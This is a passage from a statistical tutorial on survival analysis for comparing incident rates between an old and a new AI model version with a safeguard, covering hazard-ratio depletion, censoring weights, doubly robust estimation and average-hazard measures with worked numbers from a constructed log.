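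When incidents are rare, it is also easier to tell depletion from a real change in the safeguard's effect. Post and colleagues showed that times to first incident can't distinguish the two without further assumptions, but assumptions about how strong a hidden factor could be may rule depletion out. Abrahamowicz and colleagues tested this with a simulation modelled on a study of 41,146 kidney patients, about a tenth of whom died during follow-up. When the effect of a transplant really changed over time, a test for a changing hazard ratio detected the change in every dataset. When the effect was constant but a hidden factor had a tenfold effect, the test falsely detected a change in 8.7% of datasets, not far above the 5% expected by chance.

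### Two standards for the same estimate

These results seem to contradict the simulation by Barros and Häggström, where the error was largest, at 17%, when 90% of records were censored. Only 10% of subjects then have an event, and Abrahamowicz and colleagues found little bias under those conditions.

Abrahamowicz and colleagues compare the estimate with the conditional ratio, which is the effect on an individual, while Barros and Häggström compare it with the marginal ratio under complete follow-up. When most records end early, little depletion has occurred, so the estimate is close to the conditional ratio and far from the marginal ratio that years of depletion would produce.

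The numbers fit this explanation. In the most similar scenario in Abrahamowicz and colleagues' study, each standard deviation increase in a risk factor doubles the hazard, which gives a spread of risk much like that in Barros and Häggström's study. In that scenario, 10% of people had an event and the relative bias was only 4% on the log scale. If the bias is the same for Barros and Häggström's subjects, their average estimate of 0.41 implies a conditional ratio of about 0.40. The estimate would then be almost right for an individual subject, but 17% too low for a population followed until everyone has had an event.

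A safety team will seldom want the ratio under complete follow-up, which is even less realistic when incidents are rare. The team more likely wants to know how the safeguard affects a given account, or how many incidents it prevents in the next year. When incidents are rare throughout the log, the team can use one number for both questions. If the hazards in the constructed log are divided by 100, the conditional ratio is 0.5 and the ratio of the two versions' 12-month risks is 0.503.

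There is no general threshold below which incidents are rare enough for the hazard ratio to approximate the risk ratio. In *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, Dumas and Stensrud (2025) accepted a 2% difference between the two ratios. A five-year risk of 10% was low enough to meet that limit in one of their two invented trials but not in the other. They prefer to estimate the risks directly from survival curves.

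If the safeguard helps some accounts more than others, the estimate approaches an average in which high-risk accounts count for more. In one of Dumas and Stensrud's examples, a treatment halves a yearly hazard of 0.05 in half of the patients and does nothing for the other half, whose hazard is 0.10. The overall ratio in the first year is 0.125/0.15 = 0.83, which is higher than 0.75, the midpoint of the two groups' ratios. Post and colleagues define the causal hazard ratio for a population as this ratio of average hazards over everybody who started. It is the right figure for predicting the total number of incidents, but it could mislead a customer whose account differs from the typical high-risk one.

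### How many incidents a comparison needs

When incidents are rare, the main difficulty is usually that there are too few to estimate the hazard ratio precisely. Its precision depends on the number of first incidents, and hardly at all on the number of accounts without one. If p₀ and p₁ are the two versions' shares of the accounts at risk, the standard error of ln θ after d first incidents is about 1/√(d × p₀ × p₁), which is 2/√d for groups of equal size.

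The last period of the hormone trial, which had 65 events, is a good check on this approximation. The approximation gives a standard error of 0.25 and a 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 1.14 around the estimate of 0.70. The published interval is 0.42 to 1.14.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the true ln θ has to lie 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Solving for d gives a formula that the statistician David Schoenfeld published in the early 1980s:

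d = (1.96 + 0.84)² / [p₀ × p₁ × (ln θ)²]

With equal groups, detecting a ratio of 0.5 takes about 65 first incidents, and detecting a ratio of 0.8 takes about 630. The next table shows how many accounts, split evenly between the versions, would produce that many first incidents if the constructed log's hazards were divided by 100.

| True hazard ratio | First incidents needed | Accounts needed, 3 months of follow-up | Accounts needed, 12 months of follow-up |
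|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65 | 60,000 | 15,000 |
| 0.8 | 630 | 490,000 | 120,000 |

The 1,000 accounts in the constructed log would have about one first incident in three months. Even with 65 incidents, the confidence interval around a ratio of 0.5 would run from roughly 0.3 to 0.8, so a shift of 0.004 from depletion would not matter.

Real rollouts usually need more incidents than this. If only a tenth of the accounts are on the new version, p₀ × p₁ falls from 0.25 to 0.09, and detecting a ratio of 0.5 takes about 180 incidents. Treatment weights raise the number again, because unequal weights make the estimate less precise. If the new version has only three months of follow-up, incidents on the old version after month 3 don't count towards the total.

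Splitting the incidents by quarter or by year leaves even fewer in each period. In one set of simulations by Abrahamowicz and colleagues, a treatment raised the hazard by 30% in 4,000 people, with no hidden risk factor, yet in any given year 10 to 14% of the simulated trials showed the treated group doing better. A safety team with a few dozen incidents can expect its quarterly ratios to vary widely, so one bad quarter doesn't show that the safeguard has stopped working.

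A team can get more events by including less serious incidents or near misses. The ratio then describes the safeguard's effect on the broader category, in which most events will be minor. For example, a filter that blocks file deletions might halve the serious incidents and leave the rest unchanged. If serious incidents were a tenth of the total, the combined ratio would be 0.95, and detecting it would take about 12,000 incidents.

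## When one group is followed for less time: weighting by the probability of still being observed

In some clinical trials, one group has less follow-up by design. An adaptive trial changes its design as results come in, for example by adding a treatment halfway through or by sending more of the later patients to the treatment that is doing better. Patients on that treatment then start later on average, so the trial's closing date cuts off, or censors, more of their records. A new model version is in the same position as a treatment added late. Boyd, Kittelson and Gillen (2012), in *Estimation of treatment effect under non-proportional hazards and conditionally independent censoring*, present an estimator of the hazard ratio that removes the influence of censoring even when the two groups have different amounts of it.

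The correction uses censoring weights. If only half of the new version's accounts started early enough for the log to cover their sixth month, each of those accounts counts twice in that month, once for itself and once for an account that started too late. This gives the new version as much weight in month 6 as it would have if no record had ended early.

### Two origins of the same weight

Luo and Xu (2022) recount in *Doubly Robust Inference for Hazard Ratio under Informative Censoring with Machine Learning* that James Robins proposed these weights in 1993, and that Robins and Finkelstein applied them to an AIDS trial in 2000. Both works addressed informative censoring, where the patients who leave a study differ in risk from those who stay.

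Xu and O'Quigley, also in 2000, started from the fact that a Cox ratio depends on censoring whenever the true ratio changes over time, even if censoring is unrelated to risk. They weighted each event by how much it lowers the survival curve. Luo and Xu point out that this is algebraically the same weight.

The six-row log from the first section shows why. On the old version, account A's incident lowered the Kaplan–Meier curve by 0.25 (from 1 to 0.75), and account C's lowered it by 0.375 (from 0.75 to 0.375), so C counts 1.5 times as much as A. Account B left between the two incidents, and two of the three accounts then at risk stayed, so the estimated probability of still being observed afterwards is 2/3. Weighting C's incident by one divided by that probability also gives 1.5.

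Early versions of the method allowed only simple patterns of censoring. Xu and O'Quigley assumed that censoring was the same in both groups, and Boyd and colleagues let it differ between groups but not with other characteristics. Nguyen and Gillen (2017), in *Censoring-robust estimation in observational survival studies*, let it depend on those characteristics too, using a survival tree to sort subjects into subsets with similar censoring. A comparison of model versions also needs treatment weights, because customers choose their version. Hernán and colleagues combined treatment and censoring weights in 2001.

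### The weighted equation

Write G(t) for the probability that an account's follow-up has not been cut short by time t, given its version and characteristics. G concerns only censoring, so an incident does not lower it. An account's combined weight at time t is

w(t) = 1 / [P(the version it had) × G(t)]

The first factor, the probability from the propensity score, stays fixed. The second usually falls over time, so the weight grows as long as the account remains in the log.

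The ordinary Cox estimate is the value of θ at which observed and expected incidents on the new version agree. Luo and Xu set out the weighted form of this equation for censoring weights, and Luo, Rava and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Estimation under Possibly Misspecified Marginal Structural Cox Model*, add the treatment weights. With x = 1 for an account on the new version and x = 0 for one on the old,

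sum over all first incidents of w(t) × [x − m(t)] = 0

m(t) = θW₁(t) / [W₀(t) + θW₁(t)]

Here w(t) and x belong to the account that has the incident at time t. The total weights of the accounts at risk at that time are W₁(t) on the new version and W₀(t) on the old one, and m(t) is the probability that an incident at time t happens on the new version.

Suppose the log covers the sixth month for all of the old version's accounts but only half of the new version's. After treatment weighting, each version in the constructed log starts with 1,000 accounts. By month 6, the old version has 814 accounts at risk, and the new version has 443 that the log still covers. Each of those 443 gets a censoring weight of 2, which raises the new version's count to 886. If θ is 0.64, m is 0.41 with the censoring weights and 0.26 without them. Leaving aside the treatment weight, an incident on the new version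 adds 2 × (1 − 0.41) = 1.18 to the sum, and one on the old version subtracts 0.41.

### Working through a log with staggered uptake

Suppose the new version came out 12 months before the cut-off date instead of three, and its 400 accounts started at an even rate from then on, so their follow-up is spread evenly between 0 and 12 months. Every account on the old version has at least 12 months of follow-up. The hazards are the same as before.

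The analyst first chooses a common window. Gorfine and Nevo (2026), in *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models*, argue that this choice is part of defining what a Cox ratio estimates. They suggest using the same window for all the studies being compared, with no censoring before it ends. In the staggered log, a team could do this with a six-month window by keeping only the 200 new-version accounts that are at least six months old. With censoring weights, the team can keep all 400 accounts and use a longer window, here 12 months.

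The next step is to model G. When the cut-off date is the only cause of censoring, G(t) is the share of accounts that started at least t months before that date, which is 1 − t/12 for the new version and 1 for the old.

| Month | G(t), new version | Censoring weight | New-version accounts at risk in the log | After censoring weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 400 | 400 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 268 | 357 |
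| 6 | 0.50 | 2 | 162 | 325 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 4 | 75 | 300 |
| 11 | 0.08 | 12 | 24 | 287 |

The last column shows how many of the 400 accounts would still be at risk if the log had covered all of them for the whole year. At each incident time, the analyst multiplies each at-risk account's censoring weight by its treatment weight. An ordinary Cox program can handle these weights if the analyst splits each account's record into short intervals and gives every interval its own weight.

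With treatment weights alone, the Cox ratio in a very large log of this kind is about 0.61. Adding censoring weights raises it to about 0.64, which matches the ratio from following both versions for a full year. Unlike fixed event-probability weights, censoring weights leave the ratio at 1 when the safeguard has no effect.

The ratio of 0.64 still averages a hazard ratio that rises from 0.50 to 0.82 over the year. But as Luo and colleagues show, this average depends only on how incident times are distributed on the two versions within the window. It no longer depends on who chose which version or when the accounts started. (Meng and colleagues would replace the hazard ratio altogether with a ratio of average hazards.)

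*Simultaneous inference procedures for the comparison of multiple characteristics* uses another average hazard ratio that does not depend on censoring and is easier to explain. It compares pairs of accounts, one picked at random from each version. In the constructed log, the new-version account has an incident first in 15.8% of pairs and the old-version account does in 25.0%, so the ratio is 15.8/25.0 = 0.63. In the remaining pairs, neither account has an incident within the year. An analyst can calculate the ratio from the two survival curves, but only if both curves reach the end of the window.

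Stabilising the weights, a common practice, would undo the correction. To keep weights small, analysts often multiply each one by the overall probability of still being observed on the same version. This is harmless if the only problem is that some kinds of account leave more readily than others. But in the staggered log, this overall probability is the same as the probability used to calculate each weight, so every censoring weight becomes 1 and the ratio returns to 0.61.

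### Large weights and standard errors

The late weights are worth checking closely before anyone reports the result. By month 11, 24 accounts represent 287, or about 12 each. A low-risk account on the new version also has a treatment weight of 3.2, so one incident on such an account would count as 38. There is only about a one-in-five chance that the log contains an incident on the new version in the final month, and the estimate depends noticeably on whether it does.

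Analysts often cap such weights. In their simulations, Luo and Xu kept the estimated probability of still being observed at or above 0.01, and Luo and colleagues used a minimum of 0.05, which limits the censoring weight to 20. In the staggered log, capping the weight at 4 gives a ratio of 0.63, which describes neither the observed follow-up nor a full year of it. Shortening the window to nine months also limits the weight to 4 and gives a corrected ratio of 0.62 (0.60 without censoring weights). A shorter window is usually the better choice because its ratio describes a definite period of follow-up.

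The correction is also small compared with chance variation in a log of 1,000 accounts. The staggered log would contain about 178 first incidents in the year, so the standard error of ln θ is at least 0.15. Moving from 0.61 to 0.64 changes ln θ by only about 0.06. If every hazard were a hundredth as large, both ratios would be 0.50 and late starters would not need censoring weights.

Boyd and colleagues supply a robust variance for their estimator. In most software, the robust variance treats the estimated weights as known. *On the Conservativeness of Robust Variance Estimators* (Morita, Orihara and colleagues, 2026) examines this approach for Cox models with propensity-score weights. In large samples, the standard errors are, if anything, too large when the weights target the whole population, as treatment weights do, but they can be too small with other weights. In one simulated scenario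 with 10,000 subjects, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 91.5% of the time with weights for the effect among the treated and 92.3% with overlap weights.

Morita and colleagues did not study censoring weights, but they note that the variance must account for the weights being estimated. The bootstrap does this if the analyst resamples whole accounts, with all their monthly intervals, and re-estimates the propensity score and G in each resampled log.

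### Months that no account has reached

In the original constructed log, every new-version account has exactly three months of follow-up. G(t) is zero after month 3, so the weight would be one divided by zero, and there is no account in month 4 whose weight could be raised. Luo and Xu rule this case out by assuming that, for subjects of every kind in both groups, the probability of still being observed at the end of the window is above some positive minimum. In the staggered log, a window of exactly 12 months is at the edge of this condition because G reaches zero on the last day.

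The team therefore has to cut the window to three months. Every account is then followed for the whole window, so every censoring weight is 1 and the ratio is again 0.54.

A few early testers do not solve the problem. Suppose five of the 400 new-version accounts had started nine months before the others. The condition would then hold for almost the whole year, but each of the five would have a censoring weight of 80 after month 3. Customers that a developer invites to test early are also unlikely to resemble the rest, and five accounts are too few to adjust for the difference.

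Less extreme uptake patterns raise the same concern. In the staggered log, all the accounts observed in month 11 started in the first month after the release. The weighting is valid only if later starters with the same characteristics will fare as these did. If high-risk customers adopted the new version sooner, G has to depend on risk level. For example, if half of the high-risk accounts but a quarter of the low-risk ones have reached month 9, the high-risk accounts should get a weight of 2 and the low-risk ones a weight of 4. Giving both the same weight would overrepresent high-risk accounts.

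The team can partly check whether start dates matter by comparing incidents in the first three months of use between early and late starters on the same version. If the late starters have more incidents, either they are riskier or the threats have changed, and the early starters' later months are a poor guide to the late starters' later months.

### Accounts that leave because they are risky

Customers' departures, unlike the cut-off date, can depend on incident risk. When they do, they can bias a comparison even if both versions have the same follow-up.

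Suppose that high-risk accounts in the original log leave the old version at a rate of 0.20 per month, perhaps after near misses, and that no other accounts leave. Over a three-month window, about 17 of the old version's 50 high-risk accounts leave, which is less than 3% of its 600 accounts. Treatment weights still make high-risk accounts 20% of each version at the start, but by month 3 they are only 7.2% of the old version's accounts at risk, compared with 12.4% if nobody had left. This lowers the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the old version's three-month risk from 11.4% to 9.7%, so the safeguard seems to prevent 34% of incidents instead of 44%. A safeguard with no effect would seem to raise the risk by 17%.

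*Competing risk multistate censored data modeling by propensity score matching method* notes the same direction of error: the survival curve is too high when those most likely to have the event also tend to leave. It uses propensity-score matching as a remedy, but matching on characteristics at the start makes the groups alike at the start, and these losses happen later.

*Cautionary note* (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2018) demonstrates this with a simulation of 10,000 subjects. A characteristic with three levels affected treatment, outcome and dropout. Between its lowest and highest levels, dropout rose from 18% to 38% among untreated subjects and from 62% to 82% among treated subjects. The true odds ratio among the treated was 2. Matching on the propensity score gave 1.75 on average, even though it had balanced the characteristic at the start. Also weighting each matched subject who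 remained by one over the probability of remaining gave an average of 2.00. Using treatment weights instead of matching gave almost identical results, with and without the correction for dropout.

They worry that a good balance table may falsely reassure researchers. One example they give is a diabetes drug study that matched patients closely and then censored anyone who switched treatment. If patients on many other medicines switched more often, the balance would have been lost during follow-up. The same concern applies to accounts that change version.

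In the constructed log, the correction works if the log records risk levels. After three months, 55% of high-risk accounts on the old version would not have left, so each one still observed has a censoring weight of 1/0.55 = 1.82. These weights restore high-risk accounts' share of the accounts at risk to 12.4% and the estimated risk to 11.4%. Weights based on the version alone would not help, because they would weight high-risk and low-risk accounts equally.

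Simulations by Luo and Xu confirm the point. They used 1,000 subjects and a true hazard ratio of 0.37 that stayed constant over time, so informative censoring was the only source of bias. About a quarter of subjects reached the end of the study, and 40% of the rest left before it. The averages below were taken on the log scale and then converted back into ratios.

| Method | Average ratio, simple censoring | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average ratio, complex censoring | Coverage of 95% intervals |
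|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox model without weights | 0.30 | 58% | 0.30 | 61% |
| Censoring weights by group only | 0.29 | 51% | 0.30 | 56% |
| Censoring weights by group and characteristics | 0.36 | 94% | 0.33 | 71% |
| Doubly robust, with machine learning | 0.37 | 95% | 0.36 | 93% |

The third row uses a Cox model to estimate G. This model was correct for the simple censoring but wrong for the complex censoring, so the usefulness of modeling who leaves depends on how accurate the model is.

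### What the log has to record about departures

Near misses happen during follow-up, so a model that uses only starting characteristics can't account for them. The usual solution is to split each record into months and use logistic regression to predict whether the account leaves in a given month from its version, its starting characteristics and what has happened to it so far. G is the product of the monthly probabilities of staying. If an account normally has a 2% chance of leaving in a month and a 30% chance just after a near miss, then an account that stays for three months despite a near miss just before the third has G = 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.67 and a weight of 1.49. Without the near miss, its weight would be 1.06.

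*Doubly robust estimator of risk in the presence of censoring* applies this approach to a trial of the cholesterol drug pravastatin, with recent cholesterol as the characteristic that changes over time. Cholesterol had hardly any influence on who left, but healthier participants, those without high blood pressure or diabetes, tended to leave earlier. A safety team therefore can't assume that the riskiest accounts are always the ones that leave.

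Near misses belong in the model for G but not in the propensity score or the Cox model's covariates, because the safeguard may prevent them. In the model for G, they are used only to determine which accounts the remaining ones represent.

The log therefore needs dated entries for near misses, complaints, and changes in permissions or use. It also needs the date of each departure and whether the customer or the developer chose it. Stated reasons for leaving help in choosing predictors, but they cannot be predictors themselves because they exist only for accounts that left.

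If the cause of departure is unrecorded and also predicts incidents, weighting fails. So do the alternatives that Penning de Vries and Groenwold list, which are filling in the missing outcomes by multiple imputation and adjusting for characteristics in a regression. The team can still calculate bounds on the risk. In the example above, the old version's three-month risk would be 9.4% if none of the 17 departed accounts went on to have an incident within the window, and 16.3% if all of them did. The new version's risk is 6.4%, below both figures, so these departures could not fully account for the safeguard's benefit, though its size would remain uncertain.

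### When the developer retires a version

Retirement ends follow-up for reasons the developer controls. If the developer shuts down the old version for everybody on one date, that date acts as a cut-off, and the accounts' ages on that day limit the common window. No old-version account has records after that date, so none can represent what would have happened later.

Retiring a version in stages can be informative, because the accounts moved first may differ in risk from the rest. A developer might start with accounts whose agents can delete files, since they have the most to gain from the safeguard. If it moves half of these high-risk accounts at the end of their second month, the remaining half can represent the whole group from then on with a weight of 2, as long as the choice of which to move depended only on logged information. If it moves all of them, the weight is undefined, and the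 comparison for high-risk accounts has to stop at month 2. The weight is also undefined after a near miss if a rule moves every account immediately after one, even if the log records near misses perfectly. Keeping a random sample of eligible accounts on the old version would preserve the comparison, but the developer would have to accept the extra risk to those customers.

Announcing a retirement date also changes customers' behaviour before the date arrives. Careful customers may move early, while those who pay little attention to their deployments stay until the end. *Statistical Methods to Adjust for Treatment Switching in Real‐World Clinical Studies* says that, in the medical equivalent, propensity-score methods require treatment and censoring at each point in time to be unrelated to the outcomes a patient would have, given everything recorded about the patient up to then. For a retired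 version, the record should include the announcement date and any messages that urged particular customers to move.

This approach treats an account's move off the old version as censoring, which suits the question of what would have happened had the account stayed. Gorfine and Nevo observe that it is often meaningful to imagine a world without censoring, but frequently not one without competing events, such as death from another cause. A developer could have kept a retired version running, so the question makes sense for the period when that was a real option.

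A developer may instead want to know how customers who start on the old version fare under the actual retirement plan. The move to the new version is part of that plan, so it does not end their records, and later incidents still count for the group that started on the old version. The two groups' hazards will become more alike after the move because both are then using the new version, so a ratio calculated this way is less informative about the safeguard itself.

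### Adding a model of the incidents

Censoring weights don't use an account's logged data to predict its incidents after it leaves. If a high-risk account with a constant hazard of 0.20 per month leaves the old version after one month, it has a predicted 33% chance of a first incident in the next two months. A doubly robust estimator adds such predictions to the weighted equation and uses the weighted data from accounts that stay to correct errors in them.

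Luo and Xu's method for randomised groups gives the right estimate in large samples if either the model of incidents or the model of censoring is correct. Luo and colleagues extend it to groups that were not randomised, where the analyst needs either a correct model of incidents or correct models of both version choice and censoring. Gabriel and colleagues showed that adding characteristics to a weighted Cox model does not provide this protection against a wrong model, but they also note that doubly robust estimators exist for the marginal hazard ratio.

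The model of incidents is hard to specify correctly. If the two versions' marginal hazards are proportional, the hazards within groups of similar accounts generally are not, because the hazard ratio is non-collapsible. An ordinary Cox model with account characteristics would then almost always be wrong. Both papers therefore use flexible machine-learning methods, such as random survival forests, which average many survival trees. The analyst divides the accounts into, say, five parts and predicts incidents in each part with models fitted to the other four, so that no account's prediction comes from a model that has fitted that account's noise.

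The last row of the table above shows the result with a random forest for each model. With complex censoring, the average ratio was 0.36 and coverage was 93%, compared with 0.33 and 71% for weights from a wrong Cox model. A flexible model for the weights was not enough alone, because with a random forest for G but no model of incidents, the standard errors were about a third too small and coverage was 78%.

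Double robustness was less reliable when the analyst combined a random forest with a wrong simpler model. In one of Luo and colleagues' scenarios, using a random forest for the incidents and a wrong logistic regression for treatment choice gave coverage of only about 80%. They attribute this to the theory for machine-learning methods, which requires all the models to approach the truth, even if some do so slowly. A forest also needs many incidents to learn from, so a safety team with a few dozen may have to use simpler models.

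Luo and colleagues have published their method as an R package, CoxAIPW. It can correct for treatment choice, informative censoring, or both. It still requires some accounts of every kind to remain under observation until the end of the window. A model of incidents could produce predictions for the new version's fourth to twelfth months, but no account in the original constructed log has reached those months, so the log has no data for correcting the predictions if they are wrong.

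## Incidents per unit of use: rates and risks that do not depend on censoring

A rate is easier to explain than a hazard ratio. The team divides the number of first incidents by the time that accounts spent in use before their first incident or the cut-off date. This rate still depends on how long the log covers each version, even though a version that has been out for a quarter as long has roughly a quarter of the exposure. In the constructed log, this dependence causes a larger error than any shift in the Cox ratio.

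### What unequal follow-up does to the plain rate

After treatment weighting, each version starts with 200 high-risk and 800 low-risk accounts. The old version then has 272.3 first incidents in 9,956 account-months over its 12 months, and the new version has 63.7 in 2,900 account-months over its 3 months.

old version: 272.3 / 9,956 = 0.0274 per account-month

new version: 63.7 / 2,900 = 0.0220 per account-month

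The ratio is 0.80, so a safeguard that halves every account's hazard seems to prevent only a fifth of incidents. If the safeguard did nothing, the new version would have 113.9 incidents in 2,816 account-months, a rate of 0.0404. The ratio would be 1.48, so the new version would look 48% worse than the old one even though the two are equally safe. Without treatment weights, even the working safeguard gives a ratio of 2.25, because high-risk accounts are also more common on the new version.

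The error comes from depletion. The old version's rate averages three dangerous months with nine safer ones, while the new version's rate covers only dangerous months.

The Cox model avoids this error because it compares accounts only with others of the same age, so it gives a ratio of 1 when the safeguard has no effect. When the safeguard is effective, short follow-up makes it look more so, with a Cox ratio of 0.54 instead of the 0.64 from a full year. A team that used both methods on the same log would report a 46% reduction from the Cox model and a 20% reduction from the plain rates.

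Nabi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Average Cause-Specific Hazard*, give the value that the plain rate approaches in a large sample when censoring is unrelated to risk:

rate → ∫ h(t) S(t) G(t) dt / ∫ S(t) G(t) dt

Here h(t) is the marginal hazard, S(t) is the share of accounts without an incident, and G(t) is the probability that the log still covers an account t months after its start. Short follow-up makes G small in later months, which gives the early months more weight. The rate therefore comes out too high if the hazard falls over time and too low if it rises, for example because customers gradually give their agents more permissions. When the rate is too low, a new version looks safer than it is.

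In one of their simulations, hazards rose over time and some subjects dropped out at random. The plain rate was about 4% too low with both 300 and 1,000 subjects. With 1,000 subjects, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 90% of the time.

The error also occurs when the two versions' follow-up periods overlap much more. In the staggered log, where new-version accounts have between 0 and 12 months of follow-up, the ratio of plain rates is 0.71 for the working safeguard and 1.19 for a safeguard with no effect.

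### When the plain rate is safe

The plain rate does not depend on follow-up if the marginal hazard is constant. It can still depend on follow-up when each account's own hazard is constant, as in the constructed log. It depends less on follow-up when incidents are rare, because there is hardly any depletion. If every hazard in the log is divided by 100, the ratio of plain rates is 0.503, even with 12 months of follow-up on one version and 3 on the other.

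Even when incidents are rare, the comparison can mislead if the hazard depends on an account's age for some other reason. Suppose every account has a hazard of 0.003 in its first month, while the customer is still setting things up, and 0.001 in every later month. The average monthly rate is about 0.0017 over three months and 0.0012 over twelve. A new version with three months of data would then look 43% worse than an old version with twelve, even if the change of version had no effect and fewer than 2% of accounts had an incident in a year. A team can check for this by calculating the old version's rate separately for each month of account age.

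Counting every incident, not just the first, would avoid depletion because high-risk accounts would stay in the calculation. In the constructed log, this would give rates of 0.048 and 0.024 incidents per account-month regardless of the length of follow-up, as long as accounts continued unchanged after each incident. But real customers often change permissions or leave after an incident, and a single badly configured account can produce dozens of incidents.

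Drug trials provide evidence on how much the choice of measure matters. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (Rufibach, Stegherr and colleagues, 2020) compared measures for 186 types of side effect in 17 randomised trials. The ratio of plain rates was on average lower than the Cox hazard ratio, which was the study's standard. The study also converted rates into risks with the formula 1 − exp(−rate × time), which assumes a constant hazard. Its reference method rated 35 differences between treatments as major. The converted rates also rated 34 of these as major when the calculation allowed for deaths and other events that prevent a side effect from being recorded, but only 21 when it ignored them.

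Assuming a constant hazard therefore caused little error in those trials. But Rufibach and colleagues calculated these risks over the same length of follow-up in both groups, whereas an old and a new model version have different lengths of follow-up by default. In the constructed log, converting the new version's three-month rate into a 12-month risk gives 23%, but the true risk is 18.6%.

### The average hazard

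The average hazard keeps the form of a rate but fixes the window over which it applies. For a window of τ months,

average hazard = [1 − S(τ)] / ∫₀^τ S(t) dt

The numerator is the probability of an incident within the window. The denominator is the mean incident-free time in the window, because the share S(t) of accounts is still adding incident-free time at each moment t. To see why the ratio is an average of hazards, note that first incidents occur at the rate h(t)S(t) per starting account at time t. Adding these up over the window gives the probability in the numerator, so

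average hazard = ∫₀^τ h(t) S(t) dt / ∫₀^τ S(t) dt

This is the plain-rate formula with G(t) removed. It weights each moment by the share of accounts still without an incident, and the log's coverage does not affect the weights. If every account is followed for the whole window, the average hazard equals the plain rate, so the old version's 0.0274 is already its 12-month average hazard. The mistake was to compare it with a 3-month average hazard.

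Chiba (2025), in *Average Hazard as Harmonic Mean*, obtains the same quantity by averaging the reciprocals of the hazards at the time of each incident in the window, then inverting the result. Speeds over equal distances are averaged the same way, using the harmonic mean.

Over a common window of three months, the average hazard in the constructed log is 0.0404 on the old version and 0.0220 on the new, a ratio of 0.54. Over twelve months, it would be 0.0274 and 0.0174, a ratio of 0.64. These ratios match the Cox ratios to two decimal places, but the two measures can differ. At 24 months, the ratio of average hazards is 0.67 and the Cox ratio is 0.68. The larger difference is that the Cox ratio, unlike the average hazard, changes with the pattern of censoring inside the window.

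The average hazard is also an absolute rate for each version, whereas a hazard ratio only compares the two. The reciprocal of the average hazard is the incident-free time accumulated per first incident. Over the first three months, this is 25 account-months on the old version and 45 on the new.

Depletion still affects the average hazard. Meng and colleagues point out that the average hazard differs from the simple average of subjects' rates because it weights subjects by their event-free time. High-risk accounts are 20% of the old version's accounts but contribute only 9% of its incident-free time over a year. The old version's average hazard is therefore 0.09 × 0.20 + 0.91 × 0.01 ≈ 0.027, compared with a simple average of 0.048 across accounts.

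### Risk by a fixed time and mean incident-free time

A team can also report the numerator and the denominator separately. The numerator is the risk by a fixed time. The denominator is the restricted mean survival time, called "restricted" because it counts no time beyond the window. The next table gives all three measures for the constructed log. The 12-month figures for the new version are what a full year of follow-up would produce.

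| Measure | Old, 3 months | New, 3 months | Comparison | Old, 12 months | New, 12 months | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First incidents per 100 account-months (average hazard) | 4.04 | 2.20 | ratio 0.54 | 2.74 | 1.74 | ratio 0.64 |
| Risk of a first incident | 11.4% | 6.4% | ratio 0.56 | 27.2% | 18.6% | ratio 0.68 |
| Mean incident-free months | 2.82 | 2.90 | 0.08 gained | 9.96 | 10.72 | 0.76 gained |

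The risk is the easiest to use for planning. A developer with 1,000 accounts on the old version can expect about 50 fewer of them to have an incident in the first three months if they start on the new version instead. But the risk at one date doesn't show when earlier incidents happened. *Analysis of survival data with non-proportional hazards* (Handorf, Smaldone and colleagues, 2020) includes two cancer studies in which a comparison at a single date could miss how a treatment's effect changed over time. In one, chemotherapy made almost no difference to survival for about two years and then helped. In the other, one type of kidney surgery had a strong benefit at first that later shrank.

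Mean incident-free time is the most direct measure of whether a safeguard delays the first incident, because it increases with a delay even if the incident still happens within the window. The gain of 0.76 months over a year seems small because most accounts have no incident on either version. Across 1,000 accounts, it adds up to 760 more incident-free account-months.

This gain is also collapsible, as Lin, Ni and Lu (2023) explain in *Matched design for marginal causal effect on restricted mean survival time*, which means that the overall gain is the weighted average of the gains in each group. Over a year, high-risk accounts gain 2.44 months on average and low-risk accounts gain 0.34. With 20% of accounts at high risk, the overall gain is 0.2 × 2.44 + 0.8 × 0.34 = 0.76 months. The developer can therefore recalculate the gain for another mix of customers by changing the weights. Over three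 months, the average gain is 2.6 days for the whole log and 4.3 days for the 400 accounts that chose the new version, because a larger share of those accounts are high-risk. Differences in risk are also collapsible, but hazard ratios and ratios of average hazards are not.

When incidents are rare, comparing the shares of accounts without an incident gives a ratio close to 1, even if one version has half the risk of the other. With every hazard divided by 100, the share without an incident after a year is 99.4% on the old version and 99.7% on the new, a ratio of 1.003, while the ratio of the risks is 0.503. *Towards the Revival of Survival Ratio* (2026) therefore recommends the ratio of risks for rare events, but notes that its weighting-based estimator then needs a model of censoring.

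### Accounts that close

All these figures treat closed accounts as censored. To estimate how many incidents will actually occur, a developer has to treat closure as a competing event, meaning one that rules out a later incident.

Suppose 5% of the remaining accounts close each month, whatever their risk. The share with a first incident within a year falls from 27.2% to about 22% on the old version and from 18.6% to about 15% on the new. One minus the Kaplan–Meier estimate would still give 27.2% and 18.6%. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues, 2024) found that this method overstated the risk of side effects in the 17 drug trials 1.2-fold on average and up to fivefold. The paper recommends the Aalen–Johansen estimate instead. At each time, this estimate multiplies the share of accounts still open and without an incident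 by the hazard of an incident, then adds up the results.

Nabi and colleagues extend the average hazard to this case by dividing the Aalen–Johansen risk by the mean time that accounts stay open and incident-free. In the example, this gives 0.029 per month on the old version and 0.018 on the new, a ratio of 0.62. If the safeguard also leads customers to close their accounts, those closures will lower the risk of an incident without making the model safer, so the team should report closures alongside incidents.

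### From a weighted survival curve to all three measures

All three measures come from the two versions' survival curves, so the analyst needs only one good estimate of each curve. Handorf and colleagues describe the standard method, a Kaplan–Meier curve with treatment weights:

Ŝ(t) = product of (1 − dʷ/nʷ) over all incident times up to t

Here dʷ is the total weight of the accounts that have an incident at that time, and nʷ is the total weight of those at risk. At the start, the weights on the old version add up to 1,000. The curve falls to 1 − 4/1,000 = 0.996 if the first incident is on a high-risk account, which has a weight of 4, but only to 0.9985 if it is on a low-risk account, which has a weight of 1.45.

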